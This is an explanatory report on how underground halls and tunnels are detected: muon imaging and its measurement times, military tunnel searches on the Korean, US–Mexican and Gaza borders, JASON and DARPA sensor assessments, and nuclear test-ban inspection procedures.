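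## Can cosmic-ray muons image the inside of a mountain?

Muons can reveal a hall inside a mountain, sometimes within days, but only if the detector is lower than the hall. Muon imaging and gravity surveys both detect missing rock, but muons arrive from known directions, so they give a much sharper picture than a gravity map.

### From the sky to the detector

Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, hit nuclei in the upper atmosphere and produce short-lived particles that decay into muons. A muon resembles an electron but is about 200 times heavier. According to *The ScIDEP Muon Radiography Project at the Egyptian Pyramid of Khafre* (2025), about 160 muons a second cross each square metre of ground at sea level.

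A typical muon has about 4 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) of energy and loses roughly 0.6 GeV in each metre of rock, so it stops after about 7 m. A few have far more energy and can cross hundreds of metres. Fewer muons arrive from directions where they have to pass through more rock.

A muon detector has several sensitive layers, and the points where a muon crosses them give its direction. Some detectors use plastic that flashes when a muon passes, and others use gas chambers. Nuclear emulsion, a kind of photographic film, needs no power, but it gives no results until someone collects and develops it.

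*Three-dimensional density and air-rock interface reconstruction with muography* (Qi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn muon counts into densities. For each direction, the analyst divides the underground count rate by the rate under open sky to get the fraction of muons that survived. A model of muon energies then gives the minimum energy a muon needed to get through, and tables convert this energy into opacity, which is density added up along the path. If a survey of the hill's surface gives the path length, dividing opacity by that length gives the average density.

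This is absorption imaging. Scattering imaging instead measures how much each muon changes direction inside an object, which depends partly on the chemical elements there. It needs one detector above the object and another below to record the muon's path on the way in and out. It suits a shipping container better than a mountain because, as *Toward using cosmic rays to image cultural heritage objects* notes, this arrangement generally limits it to smaller objects.

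Absorption imaging needs only one detector, but muons come from above, so the detector has to be lower than the hall. It can be in a tunnel or borehole, or beside a hill if the hall is higher up inside it. A detector on a flat plain receives no muons that have passed through the ground beneath it.

### Counting muons at the reference site

Suppose a flat 1 m² detector sits in a tunnel 150 m below the surface, 35 m below the middle of the reference hall's floor. A muon coming straight down through the hall crosses 135 m of rock instead of 150 m. This 10% reduction lowers the energy the muon needs to reach the detector from about 95 GeV to 84 GeV.

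*Cosmic muon flux at shallow depths underground*, by Bogdanova, Gavrilov and colleagues, gives a formula for how many muons of each energy arrive from each angle. Combining it with standard tables of how far muons travel in rock gives 0.14 muons per square metre per second per steradian through solid rock and 0.18 through the hall, an increase of 29%. (A steradian is a unit of solid angle, and the whole sky covers about 6.3 of them.)

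Measurements from a Finnish mine provide a check on this method. It predicts a total of 1.2 muons per square metre per second under rock equivalent to 210 m of water, and 0.25 under the equivalent of 420 m. *Cosmic Ray Induced Neutron Production in a Lead Target* (2024) lists measurements of 1.3 and 0.23 at those depths, which match the predictions within the measurement error. The rock above this detector is equivalent to 390 m of water, between those two depths.

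A bin is a small patch of sky within which the analyst adds up the muons. One that is 3° square and directly overhead would collect about 33 muons a day through solid rock and 43 through the hall. The random scatter in a count is roughly its square root. A five-sigma result, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, needs an excess five times the scatter. If B is the daily count without the hall and E is the daily excess, the time required in days is

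t = 25B/E² = 25 × 33.3/9.6² ≈ 9

The hall fills a much wider patch of sky than this. A bin 10° square would give the same result in about 20 hours, though with less detail.

Other detector positions take longer:

| Detector | Bin | Rock path removed | Excess muons | Time for five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m², 35 m below the hall floor | 3° × 3°, straight up | 10% | 29% | 9 days |
| 1 m², 35 m below the hall floor | 10° × 10°, straight up | 10% | 29% | 20 hours |
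| 1 m long and 10 cm wide, in a borehole 50 m to one side and 50 m below the hall's centre | 10° × 10°, at 45° | 8% | 24% | 39 days |
| 1 m², facing the hall from a valley 300 m away and 80 m below it | 1.5° high × 30° wide, 15° above the horizon | 4% | 13% | 4 to 9 months |

The last row assumes that the hall lies side-on to the detector and that the muons cross 500 m of rock. Bogdanova and colleagues' formula gives four months. The longer time comes from a depth curve in *Muon-Induced Background Study for Underground Laboratories*, which gives about half as many muons because it does not account for the extra high-energy muons that arrive at low angles. All the times assume that the detector registers every muon and that the analyst already knows which bin to examine. A search across hundreds of bins needs a somewhat longer exposure, because a large excess is more likely to appear by chance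 in one of many bins.

Variation in rock density matters much less for a muon detector below the hall than for a gravity survey. The 1% drop in density that could imitate the hall in a gravity survey would raise the muon count by only 1%, against 29% for the hall. The hall stands out less from the valley, where a band of rock 4% less dense than the analyst assumed would produce the same excess. A layer of lighter rock seen from the side would also appear as a long, low strip, as the hall does.

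### The pyramids

Khafre's pyramid at Giza was the first famous target. For *Search for Hidden Chambers in the Pyramids*, Alvarez, Anderson and colleagues (1970) placed two spark chambers, each 1.8 m square, in a room near the centre of the pyramid's base. Over several months, the team recorded more than a million muons that had crossed an average of about 100 m of limestone.

The team first tested the method on a known feature, the pyramid's four corner ridges. A muon that enters 10 m from a ridge crosses 2.3 m less stone than one that enters at the ridge, so it should be about 5% more likely to reach the detector. The four ridges appeared clearly in the data. Using only the muon data, the team also located the detector to within 1 m north to south and about 2 m east to west.

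For small changes, they used the rule that the muon count rises by twice the percentage of rock removed. A chamber 5 m high would remove about 5% of the rock along the muons' path and so raise the count by about 10%. The effect is slightly stronger at the reference site, which is deeper. Gaps between sections of the detector produced a streak on the image that they briefly hoped was a gallery. They found no unknown chamber.

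The ScanPyramids project had more success in the larger pyramid of Khufu. Morishima, Kuno and colleagues (2017), in *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid*, reported a void at least 30 m long, which three teams had detected with three kinds of instrument:

| Instrument | Position | Exposure | Result for the void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulsion films | Two places in and beside the Queen's Chamber, 40 to 50 m from the void | 98 and 140 days | More than 10 sigma |
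| Plastic detectors, 1.2 m square | Two places in the Queen's Chamber | 5 months, then more than 8 | 5 to 11% more muons than expected |
| Two gas telescopes, 0.5 m square | Outside, 17 and 23 m from stonework on the north face | 2 months | 5.8 sigma combined |

Three independent analyses agree, so an instrument fault is very unlikely. The reference hall should be easier to detect from below than this void because its muon excess is about three times as large.

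Locating the void depended on where the detectors were placed, though. From the plastic detectors' first position, the void lay almost in line with the Grand Gallery, a large known passage, and the team had to move the equipment 2.9 m to separate them. A single detector gives the direction of a void but not its distance, so the emulsion team found the distance by comparing two positions about 10 m apart.

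The void's exact shape is still uncertain. *ScanPyramids Project Continues Its Research in Khufu's Pyramid* (Asaad, 2026) reported that the team was using acoustic imaging in November to determine the void's position, dimensions and extent more precisely.

Muon detectors can measure a void precisely when they are close to it. ScanPyramids first noticed a smaller corridor, near the north face, in films exposed for 67 days. *Precise characterization of a corridor-shaped structure in Khufu's Pyramid* (Procureur, Morishima and colleagues, 2023) then combined views from passages below the corridor and to one side, with exposures of 79 to 272 days. It estimated that the corridor is 9.06 ± 0.07 m long, with a cross-section of about 2 m by 2 m. In 2023 researchers confirmed that the corridor exists by pushing a small camera through a joint between the stones and filming it.

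### Tunnels and buried chambers

Engineers used muons underground before anyone tried them on a pyramid. Alvarez and colleagues mention a 1955 measurement of the thickness of rock above an underground power station in Australia. In recent tests, researchers have usually put a detector in an existing tunnel and looked for something they already knew was above it.

Muon imaging can detect large, shallow spaces quickly. In *Muon radiography experiments on the subway overburden structure detection* (2023), one-hour measurements at a Beijing station under construction were enough to detect the lobby above the platform. *A mobile high spatial-resolution Muography instrument based on large-area Micromegas detectors* (2025) describes a detector 18 m below ground in Hefei that was aimed for about 300 hours at a river crossing over a subway tunnel. *Cosmic muon flux measurement and tunnel overburden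 structure imaging* (2020) reports tests under the equivalent of 15 to 30 m of rock and suggests that the method should work to a few hundred metres with longer exposures.

*Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably a previously unknown burial chamber, 2 to 3.5 m across, under Naples. The researchers left two emulsion detectors, each 0.15 m² in area, in a cellar 18 m below the street for 28 days. Both recorded an excess of muons from a spot about 8.5 m below the surface, but nobody could get in to confirm that it was a chamber.

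The Naples team depended on a laser-scanned model of every accessible cellar, cistern and staircase, because a muon image superimposes everything above the detector. A heavy wall missing from the model still cast a shadow across the new chamber. A second possible cavity showed up in data from only one detector, so the team could not locate it. An inspector working under a foreign bunker might have no such model and would have to work out all the halls, shafts and tunnels from the muon data.

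The TianQin tunnel in southern China is closer in depth to the reference site. Qi and colleagues placed a detector 30 cm square at three positions there, about 100 m below the surface, for one to two weeks each. They saw no unexpected voids. Their reconstruction of the hillside's height was off by 5.1 m on average, mainly because they had assumed that the rock was equally dense throughout. In a simulation with five such detectors and two months of data, they recovered an air-filled cube 25 m on a side, 50 m above the detectors. This is good evidence that small detectors could find a hall like the reference one, although the simulated rock was uniform apart from the cube and two denser blocks.

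Detectors can also work slightly deeper. *Data-driven analysis of muon flux variations in muography time series* (2026) reports measurements from about 145 m and 170 m underground in the Sos Enattos mine in Sardinia, one shallower and one deeper than the worked example. The number of muons varies with time as well as direction, partly because the atmosphere warms and cools. Comparing different directions during the same exposure removes most of the variation over time.

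### Was JASON right?

Happer and colleagues, writing for JASON in 1999, knew of Alvarez's search but concluded that earlier work showed the "complete impracticality" of using muons or neutrinos to sense underground structures. They saw no new evidence that either particle was useful for detecting such structures or determining their layout.

That was too strong as a statement about muons in general. Detectors have since found unknown voids through about as much stone as covers many bunkers. At the larger variant of the reference site, a muon survey could also distinguish halls with 30 m of rock between them, which a gravity survey probably could not. The halls would appear from below as separate bright patches, so a few detector positions could establish much of the layout.

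But JASON was looking mainly for methods that work in secret or from more than 1 km away, and its judgement still holds for those uses. All the discoveries came from detectors that stayed within about 100 m of the void for weeks or months, with the owner's permission. Pyramids are also unusually convenient because they stand above the plain and have rooms near the base where detectors can be placed. A bunker is unlikely to have a tunnel underneath it that an inspector could use in the same way.

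### Detectors in boreholes

Putting the detector in a borehole removes the need for an existing tunnel. Guardincerri, Rowe and colleagues measured muons at four places in a tunnel at Los Alamos and reconstructed the shape of the ground above (*3D Cosmic Ray Muon Tomography from an Underground Tunnel*, 2018). They named borehole detectors as an important next step. Researchers had already published several designs by then, and *A borehole muon detector with SiPM-on-tile technology* (2025) describes a newer one, which uses small plastic tiles with a light sensor on each. Borehole detectors exist, but using one to find an unknown hall 100 m down would be new.

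Their main advantage is range. Cross-borehole radar needs holes within about 30 m of each other, while the calculation above suggests that a muon detector could recognise the reference hall from 50 m to one side. A 500 m line would then need five holes about 160 m deep, or 800 m of drilling instead of 2.3 km. Each hole would have to extend below the hall and stay open for more than a month.

### Artificial muons

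An artificial muon beam could shorten the measurement time. With a source on one side of the mountain and a detector on the other, the muons could also cross it horizontally, at the level of the underground hall.

No accelerator-based muon source is ready for field use. *The muon collider* (2026), which is mainly about a proposed particle accelerator, describes imaging with accelerator muons as a future possibility. The object would have to lie between the end of the beam and a detector, so the paper suggests imaging objects that are near the accelerator or can be brought to it.

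In 2022 DARPA announced a programme to develop a more portable muon source, using powerful lasers to make muons of 10 to 100 GeV or more. It named finding underground chambers and tunnels as a possible use. By 2025, physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had detected muons produced by laser-accelerated electrons, but their experiment tested the source, not imaging.

Muons need very high energy to cross a mountain. A 10 GeV muon stops after about 19 m of rock and a 100 GeV muon after about 160 m. Crossing the 500 m of rock in the valley example takes about 400 GeV, four times the lower bound of DARPA's most ambitious target.

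## What have armed forces learned from looking for tunnels and bunkers?

Armed forces have usually found tunnels through informers, patrols and the builders' mistakes. Geophysical instruments have mostly helped them find the exact position of tunnels they had already roughly located. The best public evidence comes from the Korean and US–Mexican borders, since governments seldom disclose how they found another country's bunkers.

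### Why states dug deeper after 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft with guided bombs could hit almost any building above ground, including command posts and hardened aircraft shelters. Many countries responded by moving assets underground, according to Happer and colleagues. Sepp describes states converting caves and abandoned mines as well as digging new halls.

During the war, the US Air Force introduced a 5,000-pound bomb for buried targets. Hart (2012), in *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035*, reports that it penetrated more than 30 m of earth or 6 m of concrete in tests. Aircraft dropped two of them during the war, and the main evidence of damage was a picture of smoke coming from an entrance.

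Builders could put a facility out of reach by digging deeper. Sepp cites studies that judged a facility essentially invulnerable if it had 610 m of rock on every side. Few facilities are that deep, but even 100 m of rock put a facility far beyond the new bomb's reach.

In 1999 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made defeating underground facilities a formal objective. The plan that followed aimed to stop a facility from working, which might mean attacking its power supply or communications instead of the hall itself. Commanders therefore wanted to locate the vents and cables as well as the hall.

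### Numbers, depths and functions

The National Research Council estimated in 2005 that about 20% of the 10,000 known hard and deeply buried targets had a major strategic function. More than half of these strategic targets were in or near cities. Many of the 10,000 were shallow bunkers for artillery or missile launchers, with cover equivalent to less than 3 m of concrete. Hundreds of others, with cover equivalent to 20 to 100 m of concrete, protected leaders, command posts or weapons of mass destruction. Most of the underground command posts and missile tunnels were less than 250 m deep.

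The council described several typical facilities without naming them:

| Facility | Setting | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel for short-range missiles with chemical warheads | Remote valley | 120 m of soil and limestone |
| Reserve command post for nuclear forces | Mountains, over 200 km from a city | 400 to 700 m of sandstone |
| National command bunker | Military complex on the edge of a city | 11 m of soil, crushed rock and concrete above the roof |
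| National command bunker | Basement of a six-storey army headquarters in a city | Equivalent of 4 m of concrete |
| Biological weapons plant and store | Inside a civilian bioproducts complex | 7 m of soil |

The reference hall is most like the missile tunnel. The basement bunker is much shallower but could be harder to recognise, because the headquarters above it has its own deliveries, ventilation and power supply.

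A 2001 report to Congress put the worldwide total of hard and deeply buried targets at more than 10,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Rogue State Hard and Deeply Buried Targets?* (2005). Hart repeated that figure in 2012, and so did Martha Duncan, a retired intelligence official, in The Steady State's *Dismissing Our Intelligence Collection* after the American strikes on Iran in 2025. There seems to be no newer official count.

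The council's figure covers only identified facilities in potential adversaries' territory, while Hart's covers potential facilities worldwide, most of them unidentified.

The strategic targets show the trend better. The 2001 report listed more than 1,400, and growth of 10% a year would have raised that to about 2,050 by 2005, which matches the council's 20%. At that rate, there would be about 13,500 known strategic targets by 2025, more than the total that officials still quote. Either discoveries slowed or the figure of "over 10,000" is out of date.

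### The tunnels under the Korean border

North Korea dug tunnels under the demilitarized zone, the strip of land that separates it from South Korea, apparently to prepare for an invasion. According to a history published by the U.S. Army, a South Korean patrol found the first tunnel in 1974 after seeing steam rise from the ground and hearing explosions below.

Intelligence reports suggested there were more tunnels near Cholwon, in the middle of the border. South Korea hired a mining firm, which drilled 69 boreholes and found nothing. American army engineers, who normally drilled wells for military bases, joined the search in March 1975 and worked day and night. After twelve days, one of their drills broke into the second tunnel, 47 m down.

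The Army says the tunnel is 1.2 m high and 0.9 m wide, but also claims that 30,000 soldiers an hour could have passed through it. That is more than eight a second, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. At the stated size, the missing rock would reduce gravity at the surface by less than 1 µGal. Even a tunnel 2 m square would reduce it by 3 µGal, well below the 10 µGal that a surveyor can reliably measure in the field.

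Drilling blind was not much more practical. The border is about 250 km long, so it would take a row of 125,000 to 250,000 boreholes to guarantee hitting every tunnel 1 to 2 m wide. Even cross-borehole radar, with holes 30 m apart, would require more than 8,000.

A North Korean defector reported the third tunnel, near the village of Panmunjom. Kim Se-kon, a geologist on the drilling team, recalled that the defector's description was hard to match to the ground because the place looked different from the southern side. In June 1978 there was an explosion in an abandoned borehole, apparently from a faulty dynamite charge planted years earlier. The engineers dug their own tunnel nearby and reached the North Korean one in October.

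Searchers found a fourth tunnel in the mountainous east in 1990. By then hundreds of South Korean and American personnel had spent 16 years on the search. They had studied aerial photographs, listened for digging with seismic sensors, lowered magnetometers down boreholes and sent radio waves from one borehole to another. They also lost at least one drilling rig in the mountains.

Happer and colleagues concluded that the four tunnel discoveries were due mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Drilling and geophysics mostly located tunnels that defectors had already described. The Army's history broadly supports this, since steam revealed the first tunnel, and a defector and a stray explosion led to the third. The second is a partial exception because drilling found it, though intelligence reports had suggested where to drill.

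Defectors also said that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If they were right, the search found at most a third of them. The estimate is hard to check because a defector might have counted an unfinished tunnel or repeated a rumour.

South Korea appears to have announced no new tunnel since 1990. Business Insider's *South Korean 'Tunnel Hunters' Fear Surprise Attack By North Korea* describes private searchers, including a Catholic priest, who were still looking more than 20 years later. Happer and colleagues suggested in 1999 that a growing number of defectors might lead to more discoveries. Many thousands of North Koreans have reached the South since then. Few of them would have known about military digging, but the apparent lack of new announcements still makes it somewhat less likely that eight large tunnels remain.

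Korea is a good guide to how a search works, but it understates what instruments can detect, because these tunnels had cross-sections of at most a few square metres, compared with 300 m² for the reference hall. Happer and colleagues nevertheless concluded from Korea that underground structures in general are very hard to find, especially below 30 m, even for searchers with years of access to the ground above.

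### Smugglers' tunnels on the US–Mexican border

US auditors have evaluated the search for tunnels under the Mexican border several times. *CBP's Strategy to Address Illicit Cross Border Tunnels* (2012), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, reports that more than 140 tunnels had been discovered since 1990. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the border, had been looking for detection technology since 2008 but had found none that worked effectively in the conditions there.

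Agents relied on other methods, depending on the type of tunnel. They looked for sinkholes above crude, shallow tunnels and patrolled the storm drains that smugglers connected their tunnels to. To find the long tunnels with lighting and rails, which often start and end inside buildings, they relied on criminal investigations.

The next audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021), raised the count of tunnels found to about 190. It credited the discoveries to "manual methods", such as routine patrols and watching traffic patterns. CBP still lacked adequate technology to detect tunnels or digging. Officials told the auditors that little suitable equipment had existed, partly because commercial demand was low.

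DHS finally approved a network of permanent underground sensors in January 2020. CBP planned to install 6 miles that financial year and nearly 100 by 2030, but had none in use by February 2020. CBP was also late installing a separate system, a sensor cable buried along the border wall to detect climbing and digging. It had planned 40 miles by the end of September 2018 but had installed about 12 by February 2020, mainly because building the wall took longer than expected.

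The permanent sensors have since gone into service. In November 2025, DHS invited bids for a $100 million contract to expand them by the end of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration cracking down on cartel tunnels at southwest border*. DHS expects the system to locate where a tunnel crosses the border and estimate its route to the entrance and exit.

Two recent discoveries near San Diego do not settle whether the sensors work. In April 2025, agents found an unfinished tunnel about 900 m long and up to 15 m deep. The sensors are meant to find tunnels before they open, but the public account credits a specialist tunnel team and does not mention sensors. In June 2026, Mexican authorities uncovered a tunnel in Tijuana, just across the border. They believe smugglers had already moved thousands of pounds of drugs through it, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Mexican authorities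 uncover cross-border tunnel likely used to traffic drugs* (2026).

A detection rate would be more useful than a list of discoveries, but nobody has published one. GAO's *Border Security* (2017), by Congress's auditors, counted 67 tunnels discovered in fiscal years 2011 to 2016. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no targets for judging its counter-tunnel work and recommended that it set some. DHS agreed, but in 2021 its investigative agency decided that targets would not help its operations, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

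### Gaza

Israel has faced a similar problem around Gaza, where Hamas dug tunnels for attacks and shelter. In 2017 Israel's State Comptroller, the national auditor, criticised the slow development of detection technology and said the government and army had prepared too slowly for the tunnels that troops met in the 2014 war.

In December 2021 Israel completed a barrier about 65 km long around Gaza, with an underground wall and sensors to detect digging. Hamas broke through the fence above ground on 7 October 2023, so the attack provides little evidence of how well the underground sensors work. The barrier was meant to stop tunnels from crossing the border, a much narrower task than mapping the tunnels inside Gaza.

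### JASON's scorecard

Border guards can put sensors anywhere on their own side. An intelligence agency looking at another country usually cannot, and this was the problem that DARPA gave to JASON. Happer and colleagues rated ten methods in 1999:

| Method | What it could reveal | Working distance | Secret use? | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and change detection | Adits, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
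| Power-line monitoring | Current and voltage | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Effluent, nuclear material | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and position of machines | Up to 1 km with geophones; aircraft or satellite with lasers | Yes | Promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Traces of chemical or biological agents | Close to the site | Maybe | Promising |
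| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Position of machines | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Gravity gradiometry | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | Close to the site | Maybe | Not promising |

All five promising methods look for surface traces or for signs that a facility is operating. The four methods meant to map the void did worse, because the void's signal is weak and they have to be used close to it. Passive electromagnetic sensing also looks for operating machines, but it is not among the promising methods because the strength of the machines' fields was unknown.

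The ratings depended on more than working distance. Chemical sensors have to be near a vent, yet they rated well because an aircraft might secretly drop one there and leave it. Happer and colleagues expected more from small sensors like this than from distant ones, which they considered feasible but mostly difficult. Their designs included a geophone on a spike that would bury itself on landing, and a radar reflector hidden in a fake rock, which could send data by switching its reflection on and off as a radar aircraft passed. They also said that a navigation device hidden on a tunnel-boring machine would reveal far more about a facility's layout than any method in the table.

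The scorecard is a poor guide for inspectors who have the owner's permission, because they could use explosives or a seismic crew openly and the "no" under secret use would hardly matter. The ratings are also judgements based largely on briefings, without detection or false-alarm rates.

Later results have changed some of these judgements:

- Imaging now deserves a higher rating than "promising". Public analysts with commercial satellite pictures can find tunnel sites that governments have not announced, as they did at Behjatabad in Iran.
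- Active seismic imaging has found small, shallow tunnels, so it is no longer merely uncertain for that purpose, although it still misses many.
- Vibration sensing remains promising for digging. Its rating looks too generous for machines in hard rock, judging by the measurements at KAGRA in Japan.
- Muon imaging, which Happer and colleagues dismissed outside the table, has since found unknown voids, but only at close range.

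Gravity gradiometry has improved, but the successful ground tests were over voids no more than a few metres down, so its "uncertain" rating is still fair for finding a deep hall. The poor rating for electromagnetic induction is also still fair for finding one.

### How analysts combine the evidence

Happer and colleagues noted that almost every study of the subject repeats the phrase "no silver bullets". The important facts tend to be scattered through a mass of other information, and no single one is conclusive. The United States set up the Underground Facility Analysis Center in 1997 to bring them together. Duncan, who spent 36 years in the Defense Department, describes it as a consortium under the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its first partners were:

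- the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications
- the intelligence centre of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces
- the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors nuclear tests
- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction
- the US Geological Survey

The center employs geologists, engineers and modellers alongside intelligence analysts. They combine reports from informers, intercepted messages, satellite pictures and published material with measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), which uses physical signatures such as vibration or heat.

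Hart outlines the method that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency taught. Analysts divide the evidence into geospatial signatures, which are visible, spectral or thermal, and geophysical ones, which are acoustic, seismic or electromagnetic. They then use engineering models to infer what equipment could have produced each signature. Together, these inferences form a footprint that may indicate what the facility does. A diesel generator, for instance, needs fuel, an air intake, an exhaust and cooling, so an analyst who detects the sound of a generator can look for signs of these too.

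Combining sources helps more when they are independent. Suppose that, among hillsides with no bunker, one in 20 has a fresh heap of rock, one in 20 has a new power line and one in 20 has been falsely reported by an informer. If these were unrelated, all three would occur together by chance on only one such hillside in 8,000. But a new quarry has both a rock heap and a power line, so the second clue adds little to the first. The informer's report adds much more, because a new quarry does not normally lead anyone to report a bunker.

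Duncan wrote to defend the agency's analysts against political criticism and gave no figures for how often the center had been right. Hart, writing 15 years after the center opened, still saw gaps in the ability to locate facilities and work out their purpose. One persistent difficulty was that satellite pictures do not show the equipment inside.

### DARPA's sensors

DARPA's Counter Underground Facilities program tried to supply better measurements. In a 2004 presentation on the program, Duckworth described its prototype ground network as a few sophisticated stations placed by hand. DARPA also wanted designs with many simpler sensors, which would be easier to deploy, and better ways to power the sensors, locate them and transmit their data.

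Ground sensors help only if someone already knows roughly where to put them. The program's airborne system was supposed to find unknown facilities as troops entered hostile territory.

Both systems worked only if the facility was in use, so Duckworth also asked researchers for ways to find dormant ones. One suggestion was to release a tracer gas in one building and see whether it came out of another, which would reveal a connecting tunnel. Another was to compare how air pressure changed at different entrances.

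DARPA has published no detection ranges or false-alarm rates for either system, and its airborne work had turned mainly to gravity by 2009.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 facilities the United States found with instruments, or how many facilities it missed. Agencies have good reason to hide how they found a bunker, because an owner who knew could remove the signature. They may also prefer not to disclose that a sensor failed.

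Official evaluations have gaps for the same reason. GAO removed sensitive information from its public report on border tunnels. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, completed a study of nuclear strikes on deeply buried targets but released no details.

Public requests for help give a rough idea of what remains unsolved. In *What capabilities exist to characterize and assess the mission* (2023), HDIAC, a Pentagon information center, asked for any technology that could determine the main purpose of a foreign government's underground facility. It would accept a partial answer and warned that the discussion might soon become classified. This suggests that characterization was still a problem 26 years after the analysis center opened, though the people asking may not have known what other parts of the government could already do.

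## How would nuclear test ban inspectors search underground?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and sets out how inspectors could search for the site of a secret one. Up to 40 inspectors could spend more than four months in the suspected country, using gravimeters, magnetometers, radar and seismic equipment. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, considers these measures more intrusive than those of any other arms control treaty. Inspectors have only rehearsed such searches so far, because the treaty is not in force.

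Nobody can order an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until it takes effect, 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, with nine of the 44 still missing. The nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In August 2026 the European Union again urged countries outside the treaty to ratify it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

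### From a tremor to a search area

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, operates most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network monitors seismic waves, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reports that it can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more.

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), an edition of the treaty and its protocol, sets out the rules for what would happen next. A member state may request an inspection based on the network's data, its own lawfully gathered technical evidence, or both, but not on an informer's report alone. The request must include estimates of the event's time, location and depth.

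The search area must be continuous and no larger than 1,000 km² (equivalent to a square about 32 km on a side), according to the US government's analysis of the protocol. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and approval requires at least 30 votes. The team must arrive within six days of the request.

Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods. They send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approval of the inspection, and may then move on to geophysical surveys unless a majority of the council votes to stop. An inspection can last 60 days, and the council can add up to 70 more. Drilling needs a separate majority vote.

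Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list 17 permitted techniques and how far inspectors practised each in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014. The main ones are:

| When | Technique | What inspectors hope to find | Practised in Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Visual search and photographs, from the air and on foot | New roads, fresh earth, cracks, sunken ground | Yes |
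| From the start | Multispectral and infrared imaging | Disturbed soil and vegetation | At least partly |
| From the start | Gamma-ray surveys | Radioactive material on the surface | Yes |
| From the start | Aftershock monitoring | Small tremors around the cavity | Yes |
| From the start | Xenon and argon sampling | Gases from the explosion | Fully or partly |
| After the progress report | Gravity mapping | Missing or broken rock | Yes |
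| After the progress report | Magnetic mapping | Steel pipes, cables and shaft linings | At least partly |
| After the progress report | Electrical conductivity surveys | Buried metal, disturbed ground | Partly |
| After the progress report | Ground-penetrating radar | Shallow buried objects | Yes |
| After the progress report | Active seismic surveys | The cavity and the broken rock above it | Partly |
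| After the progress report | Resonance seismometry | Vibrations characteristic of a cavity | No |
| After a separate vote | Drilling | Radioactive rock from the cavity | No |

Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state must let the team into the area but may protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear test. The state can declare restricted sites of up to 4 km² each and 50 km² altogether, which is a twentieth of the largest permitted search area. If it keeps inspectors out, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it has obeyed the treaty.

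### Aftershocks

An underground explosion vaporises and melts the surrounding rock, leaving a cavity. The damaged rock settles over the following days and weeks, and the cavity's roof usually falls in. Both cause small tremors, which can show inspectors where in the 1,000 km² search area to look. The tremors become rarer with time, so inspectors set out portable seismometers as soon as they arrive.

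Each tremor sends out a fast wave and a slower one, and the gap between their arrivals gives the distance. In hard rock, where the waves might travel at 5 and 2.9 km/s, a gap of half a second means the tremor was about 3.5 km away. Three stations can fix its position, and more stations improve the depth estimate. Depth helps distinguish the aftershocks of an explosion from those of an earthquake, which usually occur several kilometres down, far below any practical test tunnel.

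Mackby describes a network of 18 aftershock stations in Jordan, while Summers and Bramnik put a full set at 50. Spread evenly over 1,000 km², 18 stations would be about 7.5 km apart and 50 about 4.5 km apart. Weak tremors might reach only one or two stations in the sparser network, too few to locate them.

### Radioactive gases

Inspectors rely mainly on gases to prove that an explosion was nuclear, because aftershocks cannot prove it. These gases barely react with anything, so they can seep up through cracks. Fission produces xenon-133 and xenon-131m, and argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock.

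Outdoor air quickly dilutes these gases, so inspectors look for them in the soil. In Jordan they used a large machine that pushes a probe up to about 5 m into the ground. They drew soil air through a tube into a large balloon overnight, compressed it into a tank and took it to a portable laboratory.

Inspectors have little time because the gases decay. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so less than 4% is left after 25 days and less than 0.04% after 60. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so 30% is left after 60 days. If a state delays sampling by three days, a third of the remaining xenon-133 decays.

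A positive result does not by itself prove that there was a nuclear explosion, because factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, and cosmic rays produce a little argon-37 in limestone. A distant factory should raise xenon levels across a whole district, however, so it is unlikely to explain a high concentration under one hillside. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because well-sealed rock may trap the gases.

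### Looking for the cavity

By the time the geophysical surveys begin, inspectors should have only a few places left to check, each roughly the size of a football pitch. The cavity they are looking for might be 30 m across after a one-kiloton test, with a quarter of the reference hall's volume. By a common rule of thumb, a test of that size has to be about 120 m deep to contain its gases.

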